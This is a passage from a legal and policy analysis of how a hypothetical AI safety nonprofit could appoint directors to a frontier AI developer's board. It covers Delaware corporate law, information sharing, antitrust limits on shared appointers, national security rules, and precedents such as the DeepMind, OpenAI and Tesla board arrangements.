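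The power to choose directors is far more useful to Dunmore than the power to sue them. Its special share alone would be too small a holding to qualify it to sue. If Pelham were listed, Dunmore could qualify by buying $2 million of ordinary shares, but it would then have a financial interest in the company it was supposed to restrain. Most stockholders who qualify are investors, and they are more likely to sue over lost profits than over a risk to the public.

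Section 366 also gives Dunmore's directors a modest way to make the company more open. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit, including its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the results. The charter or bylaws may require a yearly report, publication, or certification by an outside body. Dunmore could ask for all three and have its directors press for useful measures, such as how many models failed a safety test and what the company did about each.

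### When a director may share information

Directors of Delaware companies may see almost everything their board sees, including its lawyers' advice, but they are not allowed to share all of it. The main recent ruling on this is by Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*. Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. In 2023 Illumina's stockholders elected one of the funds' candidates, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company. Teno gave the funds confidential information, which they used in a lawsuit against other directors, and the court struck it from their complaint. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal.

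Fioravanti found that earlier courts had let directors share confidential information with a stockholder in two situations:

- The stockholder had used a contractual right or its voting power to put the director on the board.
- The director also controlled the stockholder or owed it fiduciary duties, like a fund manager who sits on the board of a company the fund owns shares in. Courts reason that a person with "only one brain" cannot keep the two roles apart.

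Teno met neither condition. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information unless his duties required it.

Dunmore seems to meet the first condition, because its special share elects the director. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023), Laster wrote in a 2023 case involving the company FairXchange that directors who represent an investor carry an "implicit expectation" that they can share information with it. But the law is not entirely settled. National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) noted that a similar statement by Laster seemed to conflict with a 1993 ruling.

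A company can also limit what the director sees, either by agreeing limits in advance or by openly forming a committee without the director and keeping that committee's legal advice private. Once the director and the company are clearly opponents, the company can withhold legal advice as well. If Dunmore sued Pelham over a board seat, the directors it had appointed could expect to lose access to what Pelham's lawyers wrote about the lawsuit.

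The cases on investors' directors may not apply to a nonprofit like Dunmore. An investor usually loses money if the company's secrets leak, so the company has some reason to trust it. Dunmore would lose no money, and its researchers and campaigners might want to publish what they learned. The courts' reasoning also depends partly on what the company could reasonably expect. Pelham knows that a venture fund will discuss board papers among its partners, but it would hardly expect a campaign group to receive details of an unreleased model's weaknesses.

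Even where sharing is lawful, the stockholder may not pass the information on. For an investment fund, that may mean keeping it among a few partners. Confidentiality is probably harder for Dunmore, whose researchers write papers, campaigners brief politicians and fundraisers talk to donors. If Pelham is listed, receiving such information would also make Dunmore an insider, and it could not use the information to trade Pelham's shares. Some of Dunmore's donors may own Pelham shares, so a careless remark to one of them could have serious consequences.

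Dunmore should therefore sign an information agreement with Pelham instead of relying on these cases. The agreement could name three people at Dunmore who may receive confidential information and who do no research, campaigning or fundraising. They could use the information to judge the directors' performance, but could not publish any of it without the consent of Pelham's board. They also could not consult Dunmore's best technical experts unless the agreement covered those experts too. Anthropic's trustees have a simpler arrangement, since they can ask the company for information directly. Dunmore would need even stricter rules if it also appointed directors at one of Pelham's rivals.

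### When the appointing body becomes a controlling stockholder

Stockholders do not usually owe duties to one another, but a controlling stockholder does. Delaware rewrote section 144 in 2025 and defined the term. The definition includes anyone who has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to choose a majority of the directors, or directors who cast a majority of the board's votes. It also includes anyone who owns enough stock to elect either majority. As *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) points out, the definition therefore covers some holders whose power comes from a stockholder agreement.

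If Dunmore could appoint four of Pelham's seven directors, it would be a controlling stockholder. With three it normally would not be, unless the charter gave those three enough extra votes to outvote the others. Dunmore and a founder could also form a "control group" if they agreed to combine their powers and together controlled the board.

Anthropic's trust appears to meet the definition, because it owns all the stock that elects four of the company's seven directors. This is probably enough, even though employees can sometimes overrule the trust's choice for one of those four seats, which arguably leaves it only three to fill at its own discretion.

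Some law professors argue that the courts' older, looser idea of control survives alongside the statute. If so, a body with three seats and several vetoes might count as having control too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls the professors' claim "jaw-dropping". The statute seems to support the article, since it says that nobody is a controlling stockholder unless they meet its criteria. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, Delaware's Supreme Court has since upheld the 2025 amendments.

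Controlling stockholders must not use their power to enrich themselves at the company's expense. Under the amended section, they pay damages only for disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit. If Dunmore honestly misread a test and helped delay a harmless model, it would not owe Pelham's investors damages as a controlling stockholder, even if it had been careless.

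Deals between Dunmore and Pelham are riskier. Suppose Pelham pays Dunmore $5 million to test its models. A stockholder could sue, claiming that Dunmore had used its control to get the money. According to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), such a deal can be protected if a committee with at least two disinterested directors and the power to reject the deal approves it in good faith, or if the disinterested stockholders approve it by a majority of votes cast. Otherwise, Dunmore would have to show that the deal was fair. It would be simpler for Dunmore to take no money from Pelham beyond an irrevocable endowment agreed before the right began.

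The definition of a controlling stockholder's transaction also covers benefits other than money. An investor might argue that a delayed release benefits Dunmore by advancing its cause and attracting donations. The argument seems weak because a safer model also benefits Pelham's customers and the public, but Dunmore's lawyers should be ready for it.

Stockholders could also accuse Dunmore of aiding and abetting a breach of duty by one of its directors, even if Dunmore did not control the board. They would have to show that the director breached a duty, that Dunmore knowingly took part, and that this caused harm. The MPower stockholders made this claim against the two lenders, and it failed because the directors had not breached any duty.

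Cook explained that section 365(b) protects the appointing body too, because a director who satisfies it has met their duties, so there is no breach for anyone else to have aided. A charter clause that spares directors from paying damages may protect the director but leave the appointing body open to a claim. Dunmore's best legal protection is therefore a director who prepares well and considers all three interests.

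### Insurance and indemnity

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive. The court dismissed the MPower case before trial, but the case still took almost a year. An appointing body with an income of $2 million a year could spend much of it defending itself against a wealthy investor.

Pelham can cover much of what lawsuits might cost the directors. Section 145 lets it pay their legal costs, settlements and damages in lawsuits by outsiders, provided they acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were not acting against the company's interests. It must repay the legal costs of a director who wins. When someone sues on the company's behalf, Pelham may normally pay only the director's legal costs, and if the director loses, it needs the court's permission to pay even those. Insurance can cover some of what Pelham cannot pay itself.

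Dunmore would not get this protection automatically, because section 145 covers a company's directors, officers, employees and agents, not its stockholders. It would need several things before its first director took office:

- a contract in which Pelham agrees to cover Dunmore and its leaders against claims arising from the appointment right, except where they acted in bad faith
- payment of legal costs as they arise, since Dunmore might run out of money before the case ended
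- its own liability insurance, in case Pelham is insolvent or is the party suing
- a charter clause guaranteeing the directors' indemnity, which Pelham generally could not remove after the events that led to the claim

### An example: a model that fails its test

Suppose Pelham is a listed public benefit corporation, and Dunmore has appointed three of its seven directors. One of them, Ruth Marsh, reads in an appendix to the board's papers that a model due for release in ten days gave useful help with making a nerve agent in 6 of 40 attempts. Pelham's policy allows none. Managers have since added a filter and want to release the model on time. The table shows what Marsh can do, assuming that Dunmore and Pelham have signed an information agreement.

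| | She may | She must | She may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the board | Ask for the full results, question the testers, propose a delay, vote against release or resign | Make sure the other directors know about the failure, consider all three interests and use her own judgement | Hide the result to gain an advantage, or vote as Dunmore tells her |
| Towards Dunmore | Ask general technical questions, and tell the named recipients what the agreement allows | Follow the agreement and Pelham's code of conduct | Tell Dunmore's researchers, campaigners or donors |
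| Towards a regulator | Urge Pelham to report the result, or report suspected lawbreaking herself where the law allows | Press Pelham to make any report the law requires, and answer a valid legal order | Hand over confidential papers merely because she lost a vote |

Marsh should first tell the other six directors about the appendix, which they may not have read. She can then propose repeating the test with the filter in place and ask what each week of delay would cost. If the model passes, she might reasonably vote to release it. She may want an expert to help her read the results. Delaware courts generally let directors have help when they examine company records, but Pelham could object if the expert were a Dunmore researcher writing a public report on its models.

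If there were no information agreement, Marsh could argue that the cases on investors' directors let her tell Dunmore, since its share elected her. But Pelham's code of conduct might forbid it, as Illumina's did, and she would be taking a risk. She could still ask Dunmore's experts how to test this kind of filter, as long as her questions did not reveal that a particular model had failed.

The law is least certain on whether Marsh may go to a regulator, because the Delaware cases on appointed directors deal with sharing information with stockholders. California's 2025 law on frontier AI made large developers report serious safety incidents to the state and protected certain employees who raise concerns. An outside director probably is not an employee under that law, and a failed internal test may not count as an incident. Marsh's legal position would be stronger if Pelham had told investors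 that the model passed. That could break securities law, and a confidentiality agreement cannot stop her from reporting it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. She should see her own lawyer first, particularly if the papers contain legal advice.

Suppose the board skips the second test and votes four to three for release. The majority may well have met their legal duties, and Marsh cannot publish the result just because she thinks they were wrong. But she can have her objections recorded in the minutes, and she can resign. If she resigns over the disagreement, US securities rules require Pelham, as a listed company, to disclose this within four business days and to file any letter she gave it about resigning. The public would then learn that a director had left over a safety dispute, and Dunmore could appoint her replacement. Her letter should leave out any detail that could help someone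 misuse the model.

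## One appointing body at several rival developers

If the Dunmore Institute chose good directors for Pelham, other developers might ask it to do the same for them. Suppose one of these is Tarn AI, a hypothetical company that sells models to the same customers as Pelham. Few people are qualified to be directors, so Dunmore might want to appoint the same people to both boards. US competition law makes this difficult, even if Dunmore's motives are good.

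### What section 8 forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Nobody has to prove that the overlap caused harm, such as higher prices, because Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to collude.

The ban applies only to companies above a certain size, which the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year. For 2026, each company must have more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. This figure took effect on January 16, according to Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026). There are also exceptions for small overlaps, which depend on a company's "competitive sales", meaning its sales of products that compete with the other company's. Section 8 does not apply if any of these is true:

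- Either company has competitive sales below $5,440,200.
- Either company's competitive sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competitive sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

A developer that sells little besides AI will exceed all these limits, but a large company that sells many other things may not. If $6 billion of its $400 billion in sales came from models that compete with Pelham's, its competitive sales would be 1.5% of the total, and one person could lawfully sit on both boards. A director whose two companies become competitors after the election has a year to leave one of them.

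### Sending a different person to each board

Dunmore could appoint Ruth Marsh to Pelham's board and someone else to Tarn's. The US agencies argue that this can still break the law. The Clayton Act defines a "person" to include corporations and associations, so in their view an organisation can serve as a director of two rivals through two representatives.

The Department of Justice set out this theory most fully in a 2003 court brief about the investment firm Oaktree, which had one executive on the board of the cinema chain Regal and another on the board of its rival Loews. The brief covers organisations that compete with neither company, and quotes a leading textbook's warning that the harm could be serious if such an organisation "has an interest in limiting" competition between the two. Most charities have no such interest, but an AI safety organisation that wants Pelham and Tarn to stop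 racing each other arguably does, so Dunmore's nonprofit status may protect it less than it expects.

Dunmore's best defence is that the directors it appoints are not its representatives. The Department of Justice accepted that this depends on the facts of each case. Dunmore could point to the duties each director owes to the company, but that argument would be weaker if the directors were also Dunmore's employees, or if Dunmore had removed a director because of how they voted.

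Two cases about trade unions show how uncertain the outcome is. In 1980 the president of the United Auto Workers joined Chrysler's board, and American Motors agreed to nominate another union member to its own board. The opinion in the Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order* (1981) allowed this, with one commissioner dissenting. The commission thought an association could breach section 8 through representatives, but that Congress had not meant to cover a labour union shared by two employers. It also relied on the union's assurance that the new director would act independently and keep American Motors' secrets.

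Thirteen years later, the Department of Justice sued another union over a similar arrangement. According to the department's *Complaint* (1994), members of the machinists' union had accepted lower wages at two airlines in 1993 in return for shares and the right for their union to appoint two directors at TWA and one at Northwest. The union appointed three different people, but the department claimed that the union itself was serving as a director of both airlines. The union settled and kept its seats, on strict conditions. Dunmore could not safely rely on the 1981 opinion, since it is not a union and the commission's reasoning was largely about labour relations.

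### Microsoft's observer seat and the Musk lawsuit

Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress (Chan, 2024, *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*). But by then American, British and European regulators were all looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and a competition lawyer told Chan that this scrutiny had probably influenced the decision heavily.

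Elon Musk made the seat part of his lawsuit against OpenAI. He also alleged that Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards until March 2023. OpenAI replied that the claim was pointless because neither Hoffman nor Microsoft's observer was still there. In January 2025 the two US competition agencies responded with the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on the facts, but three of their legal arguments matter for Dunmore:

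- An observer may count as a director, so a company cannot use one to enter a meeting that section 8 closes to its directors.
- A company that chooses an agent to sit on a competitor's board can itself break the law.
- Resigning does not necessarily end a claim, partly because the company that gained secret information may still have it.

The agencies also cited a success from December 2024, when the Chinese technology company Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, after the Department of Justice raised concerns. Regulators can therefore challenge the appointment right itself as well as the people appointed.

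The change of government that month probably did not alter this position. Ferguson (2025) supported the filing in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, but would have left out an argument based on a different law, the FTC Act. He became the commission's chairman soon afterwards. The law firm Cadwalader notes in *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* that the commission was unanimous about observers. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still described heightened scrutiny in November 2025, and in January 2026 Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates* (2026) predicted more enforcement.

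The lawsuit has not settled the question. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, according to Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request block OpenAI for profit conversion* (2025). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, interprets the order as rejecting, for lack of standing (the right to bring a claim), every request except the one about charitable trust. If so, the judge did not need to decide whether observers count.

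In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The trial did not cover Musk's competition claims. Swift reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (2026) that they might go to a second phase, but that testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make them easier to prove.

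### How a shared appointer could pass on secrets

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It would apply to Dunmore even if section 8 did not. Suppose Marsh tells Dunmore that Pelham will release a model on March 3 at half of Tarn's price. Dunmore mentions this to its director at Tarn, and Tarn cuts its price or postpones a planned discount. Customers may lose out if the companies start to match each other's prices.

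Safety could suffer too. If Tarn learned the release date, it might skip two weeks of tests to launch first, and Dunmore would have accidentally made the race worse.

A court can find that the companies had an agreement even if they never signed anything or spoke to each other. According to the agencies' 2025 filing, it can infer one if a firm invites others to join a plan and they then act as though they had accepted. An organiser that competes with none of them can also be liable, as Apple was for arranging a price-fixing scheme among book publishers. Dunmore would be in a similar position if it passed promises between Pelham and Tarn. Dunmore would also take a risk if it persuaded both companies to boycott a supplier that served a reckless third developer, because courts can rule boycotts among competitors illegal without examining their effects. Serious breaches of the Sherman Act are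 crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

### The case for letting rivals slow down together

A shared appointer could also solve a problem that no single board can. Suppose Pelham's directors value the safety benefit of a three-month delay at $1 billion. Delaying alone would cost Pelham $3 billion in lost customers, but if Tarn delayed too, the cost would be only $0.5 billion. If *p* is the probability that Tarn also delays, Pelham's expected cost in billions of dollars is 0.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2.5*p*. This is less than the $1 billion benefit only if *p* is above 0.8, so Pelham should delay only if it is more than 80% sure that Tarn will delay too.

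If Tarn's directors reason in the same way, both companies may release their models even though both would prefer a joint delay. Directors chosen by Dunmore at both companies could give each board confidence that the other will also delay. But that assurance about a rival's release date is very close to what the Sherman Act forbids.

A good motive would probably not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself could be the danger. Pelham and Tarn could try to distinguish their case by showing that the delay was short and tied to a specific failed test. Courts are generally more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards limits on what companies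 sell, but an agreed delay resembles both.

Dunmore could lawfully take the weaker step of publishing the tests it thinks every model should pass and leaving each board to decide alone. Pelham might then become somewhat more confident that Tarn would delay, even without a promise from Tarn.

Even if it were lawful, a joint delay would not bind developers that had not given Dunmore seats, including those in China. Any mistake by Dunmore would also affect several leading developers at once.

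### Official guidance and existing exemptions

No US agency appears to have published guidance on whether AI developers may delay dangerous models together. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that even sharing safety research directly with each other could put developers in breach of competition law, so he wants a government or private intermediary to handle it.

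Developers can ask the government about a specific plan. The Department of Justice will say in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission gives advisory opinions, like the one on the auto workers. Dunmore should ask for a letter or an opinion before appointing a director at a second developer. A favourable answer would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

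Some existing laws come close to an exemption from competition law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when there is a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might cover an agreement between developers to delay a model that could help someone attack the country, but the government would have to initiate it. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025, which shows that a temporary exemption could expire when developers need it.

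### Four ways round the problem

| Remedy | Could the developers agree to slow down? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate trust for each developer | No | It needs more qualified trustees, and they cannot coordinate |
| Different appointees with information barriers | No | Dunmore learns little about how its directors perform |
| A government intermediary | Only if the government orders or formally sponsors it | It depends on the government's competence and aims |
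| A statutory exemption | Yes, within its terms | Developers could use it to protect their profits |

Separate trusts are the safest choice under present law. Anthropic and OpenAI already have different appointing bodies. The trusts have to be independent in practice, because if Dunmore chose every trustee and gave them all the same instructions, a court might treat them as Dunmore's representatives.

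The machinists' settlement is the best model for information barriers. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Clears the Way for Machinists Union to Retain Directors* (1994) calls its main feature a "fire wall" between the union's directors at different airlines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1994) barred these directors from exchanging confidential information or discussing fares with each other, and required each to accept the terms in writing. The union could not appoint serving officials from the same local branch to the boards of two airlines. It also had to appoint a compliance officer and let the government inspect its records.

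These terms would be awkward for Dunmore. The directors could not share an airline's confidential information with anyone outside it, including the union, except on labour matters. Without a similar exception for safety results, Dunmore could not tell whether its directors were doing their job. A small nonprofit would also struggle to keep two teams apart when the same few leaders choose all the directors. The terms would also prevent a joint slowdown, since the judgment banned agreements to "reduce flight schedules, frequency, or capacity" on routes where the airlines competed.

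Pelham and Tarn could each send test results to a government institute, which would warn both about a shared danger without revealing either company's plans. If the law allowed the institute to order a delay, the companies would be obeying that order and would not need an agreement with each other. An informal request would give them much less legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it.

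A shared appointer would clearly be allowed to arrange a slowdown itself only if it had an exemption from competition law. Congress would have to write the exemption explicitly, since the Supreme Court has said that such immunity "is not lightly implied". A sensible version would cover only delays that follow a specified test failure, limit them to perhaps three months, and require immediate notice to the Department of Justice. It should not cover agreements on prices. Even then, two leading developers might fail a model on purpose to gain time against a cheaper newcomer, so an outside laboratory should run the test.

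### Foreign control and secret work

National security law adds limits, even if Dunmore appoints directors at only one developer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review a deal that gives a foreign body control of an American company. At companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, it can also review a minority investment that comes with a board seat, an observer's seat or a right to nominate a director. If Dunmore were a British charity, its special share in Pelham could need approval, even if it paid very little. Some British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand investors get easier treatment for minority stakes, but not for deals that give them control.

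Pelham would face a separate check if it did classified work. Contractors need a security clearance for the company and for certain people who run it, and the government asks whether any foreign person can control the appointment of directors. A foreign appointing body could delay the company's clearance or put an existing one at risk.

Even if Dunmore were American, it would have to consider its directors' security clearances, which normally require US citizenship. A director without a clearance can usually sit on the board if the company formally excludes them from classified information. But that information might be what Dunmore most wants its director to see. For example, Anthropic has let the US government test in a classified setting whether its models reveal nuclear secrets.

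For some foreign-owned contractors, the US government already has a say in who joins the board. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must approve "outside directors", who have to be US citizens living in the country, able to get a clearance, and free of earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under a "special security agreement", these directors must outnumber the foreign owner's representatives. Under a stricter "proxy agreement", at least three approved people cast the owner's votes and run the business independently. The owner keeps a say only over a few major matters, such as a merger or sale of the company.

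The owner or company normally proposes the names, so the agency can veto candidates but not appoint directors. If Pelham came under such an agreement, the agency would also have to approve Dunmore's candidates for these seats. Former officials and defence executives would get approval more easily than many AI safety researchers, who often come from abroad or have worked for the developers.

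## Consent, settlement or law: how a developer could come to grant the right

No current law gives an AI safety organisation a seat on a developer's board. The Dunmore Institute can appoint directors at Pelham only if Pelham agrees or a public authority makes it agree. The table lists the possible routes, starting with the least compulsory.

| Route | Who has the leverage | When it is strongest |
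|---|---|---|
| The founders act on their own | The founders | Before they sell large stakes |
| A funder or investor makes it a condition | Anyone whose money the company cannot replace | In the first funding rounds |
| The company makes a pledge to the government | Officials who might otherwise regulate | After a scandal, or when a new law looks likely |
| The company settles with a public authority | The attorney general, regulator or prosecutor | While a deal needs approval or a case is open |
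| A legislature requires it | Congress, or the state where the company is incorporated | When voters are worried enough |

### Founders who act early

Founders can grant the right most easily at the start, when they hold nearly all the votes and have few investors to persuade. Anthropic's founders wrote a plan for directors chosen by outsiders into the documents for their first big funding round. Founders may grant the right because they do not fully trust themselves or their successors, or because it helps them recruit people who worry about AI.

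New developers still appear. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean is leaving Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with three senior colleagues. Google will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing. If the founders want an outside body to choose some of the directors, now is probably the easiest time to arrange it.

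Founders can withdraw a voluntary commitment unless someone else has a legal right to stop them. Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 2024, but the public learned this only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

A founder with most of the votes can also consent much later, sometimes because of a crisis. Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises, according to Yoshino and Lemos. The board has since made more than 200 binding decisions on posts, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations at least in part. But Mark Zuckerberg gave up only the final decision on individual posts, and he still controls who sits on Meta's board of directors.

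### Why investors' leverage falls as a company grows

Suppose Pelham's founders think that giving Dunmore three seats would make the company worth 10% less to them, but a funder insists on it. Let *p* be the probability that the founders cannot replace the funder's money, and *L* the share of the company's value they would then lose. If they care only about that value, they should agree when *pL* is more than 0.1.

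When Pelham is new, *p* might be 0.5, and *L* would be 1 because the company would have to close without the money. *pL* is then 0.5, and the founders agree. Ten years later, many investors want shares, so *p* might be 0.2, and losing one investor would only delay a data centre, so *L* might be 0.05. *pL* is now 0.01, and the founders refuse. More people also have to consent by then, because earlier investors can vote against a charter amendment that weakens their influence.

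The record fits this pattern fairly well. In 2017, Open Philanthropy got its director a seat on OpenAI's board with a $30 million grant, while Microsoft later invested billions and had no director on the board. Anthropic first provided for directors chosen by outsiders in the documents for its $124 million funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, led that round, but it is not publicly known whether he asked for the provision or the founders offered it.

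Very large investors can still set conditions on governance, but they may want the opposite of what Dunmore wants. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, and the plan then was to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit kept control, but SoftBank paid in full. SoftBank evidently cared more about owning ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors, which suggests that developers have more room to grant appointment rights than they may fear.

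### DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google

DeepMind's founders had their best chance to negotiate oversight in January 2014, when Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google was paying more than $500 million and had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

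Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. The contract was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind built artificial general intelligence, the ethics board would have sole control of it.

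On paper, this was more than the right to appoint a few directors. But the contract was secret, so nobody outside the two companies could insist that they follow it. Its most important clause also depended on an event the two sides could easily disagree about, since there is no accepted test for artificial general intelligence. Three years later, according to an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research centre, DeepMind was still refusing to name the board's members or confirm that they had ever met. Later accounts describe a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. A few months after that meeting, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

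The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had spent years asking for more autonomy and had suggested a structure that nonprofit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The journalist Parmy Olson writes in *Supremacy* (2024) that one plan would have made DeepMind a "global interest company" with its own board. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

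The attempt failed mainly because the founders had sold their shares before they bargained. Google already owned the company, so they had little left to offer. DeepMind also depended on Google's money and computers. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have had to leave their models behind and raise a great deal of money to start again. AI was also becoming central to Google's business, so with each year of talks Google had more to lose by granting independence.

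After that, the main check within Google was probably the personal influence of Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. This lasted until August 2026, when, according to Axios, he stepped aside to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

When Google was buying DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders could have asked it to give an outside body a special share in the company and to promise to keep the research there. Google might have walked away. But Facebook was also bidding, so the founders were in a much better position to ask than they ever were again.

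### The White House accord

Companies sometimes accept new rules to please a government that could impose worse ones. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that a company building frontier models should have:

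- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them

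The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable the White House published.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
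| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

The commitments on safety teams and auditors do not affect who sits on the board. The board committee is closer to an appointment right, but under the reported terms no outside body has a say in choosing its members, and a company could fill it with existing directors. Under stock-exchange rules, an "independent" director is broadly one without a significant relationship with the company, regardless of who put them on the board. Zuckerberg's votes would elect the committee's members at Meta, and the trust could have chosen most of them at Anthropic.

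The committee could still be useful to an appointing body. If one of Dunmore's directors sat on Pelham's committee, the director would regularly receive the auditor's findings, which part-time directors otherwise struggle to get. A later version of the accord could reserve one place on each committee for a director chosen by an outside body.

The pledges have no legal force. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Stan adds that companies must hire the auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

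### Attorneys general and charitable assets

A state attorney general has leverage when a charity wants to change its control of a valuable business. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can sue if a deal gives too much of them away. Investors are reluctant to buy shares while such a lawsuit is possible, so the company has a strong reason to seek the attorney general's agreement before the deal closes.

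OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is the main example. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her review took more than a year, and she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. OpenAI had to agree that its nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors before she would promise not to object. The terms also named Zico Kolter as the first chair of the safety committee.

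Jennings and her Californian counterpart could have asked for more, such as a rule letting outside bodies choose some of the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI might have resisted, but it badly needed their agreement. The attorneys general instead left the nonprofit's directors free to choose their own successors, and they had less leverage once the restructuring was complete. They could regain some if OpenAI wants to change the nonprofit's rights before it lists its shares, because they must receive advance notice of such a change.

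This route would not work at most other developers. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic did not grow out of charities, so an attorney general has no charitable assets to bargain over.

### Directors required by regulators and prosecutors

A company that has broken the law, or is accused of it, may agree to change its board in order to end the case.

| Company | Authority and cause | Change to the board | Who chose the new directors |
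|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers Squibb, 2005 | Federal prosecutors, over misleading sales figures | One extra outside director | The company, but prosecutors had to find the person acceptable |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | The Federal Reserve, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission | Four directors replaced within the year | The company |
| Tesla, 2018 | The Securities and Exchange Commission, over Musk's tweet that he had funding to take the company private | Two new independent directors, and Musk had to give up the chair for at least three years | The company |

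Tesla's settlement shows that adding board seats may change little when the company chooses who fills them. One of the two new directors was Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, who owned about three million Tesla shares and had recently called Musk a close friend. He may have been an able director, but a regulator probably would not have chosen him to keep Musk in check.

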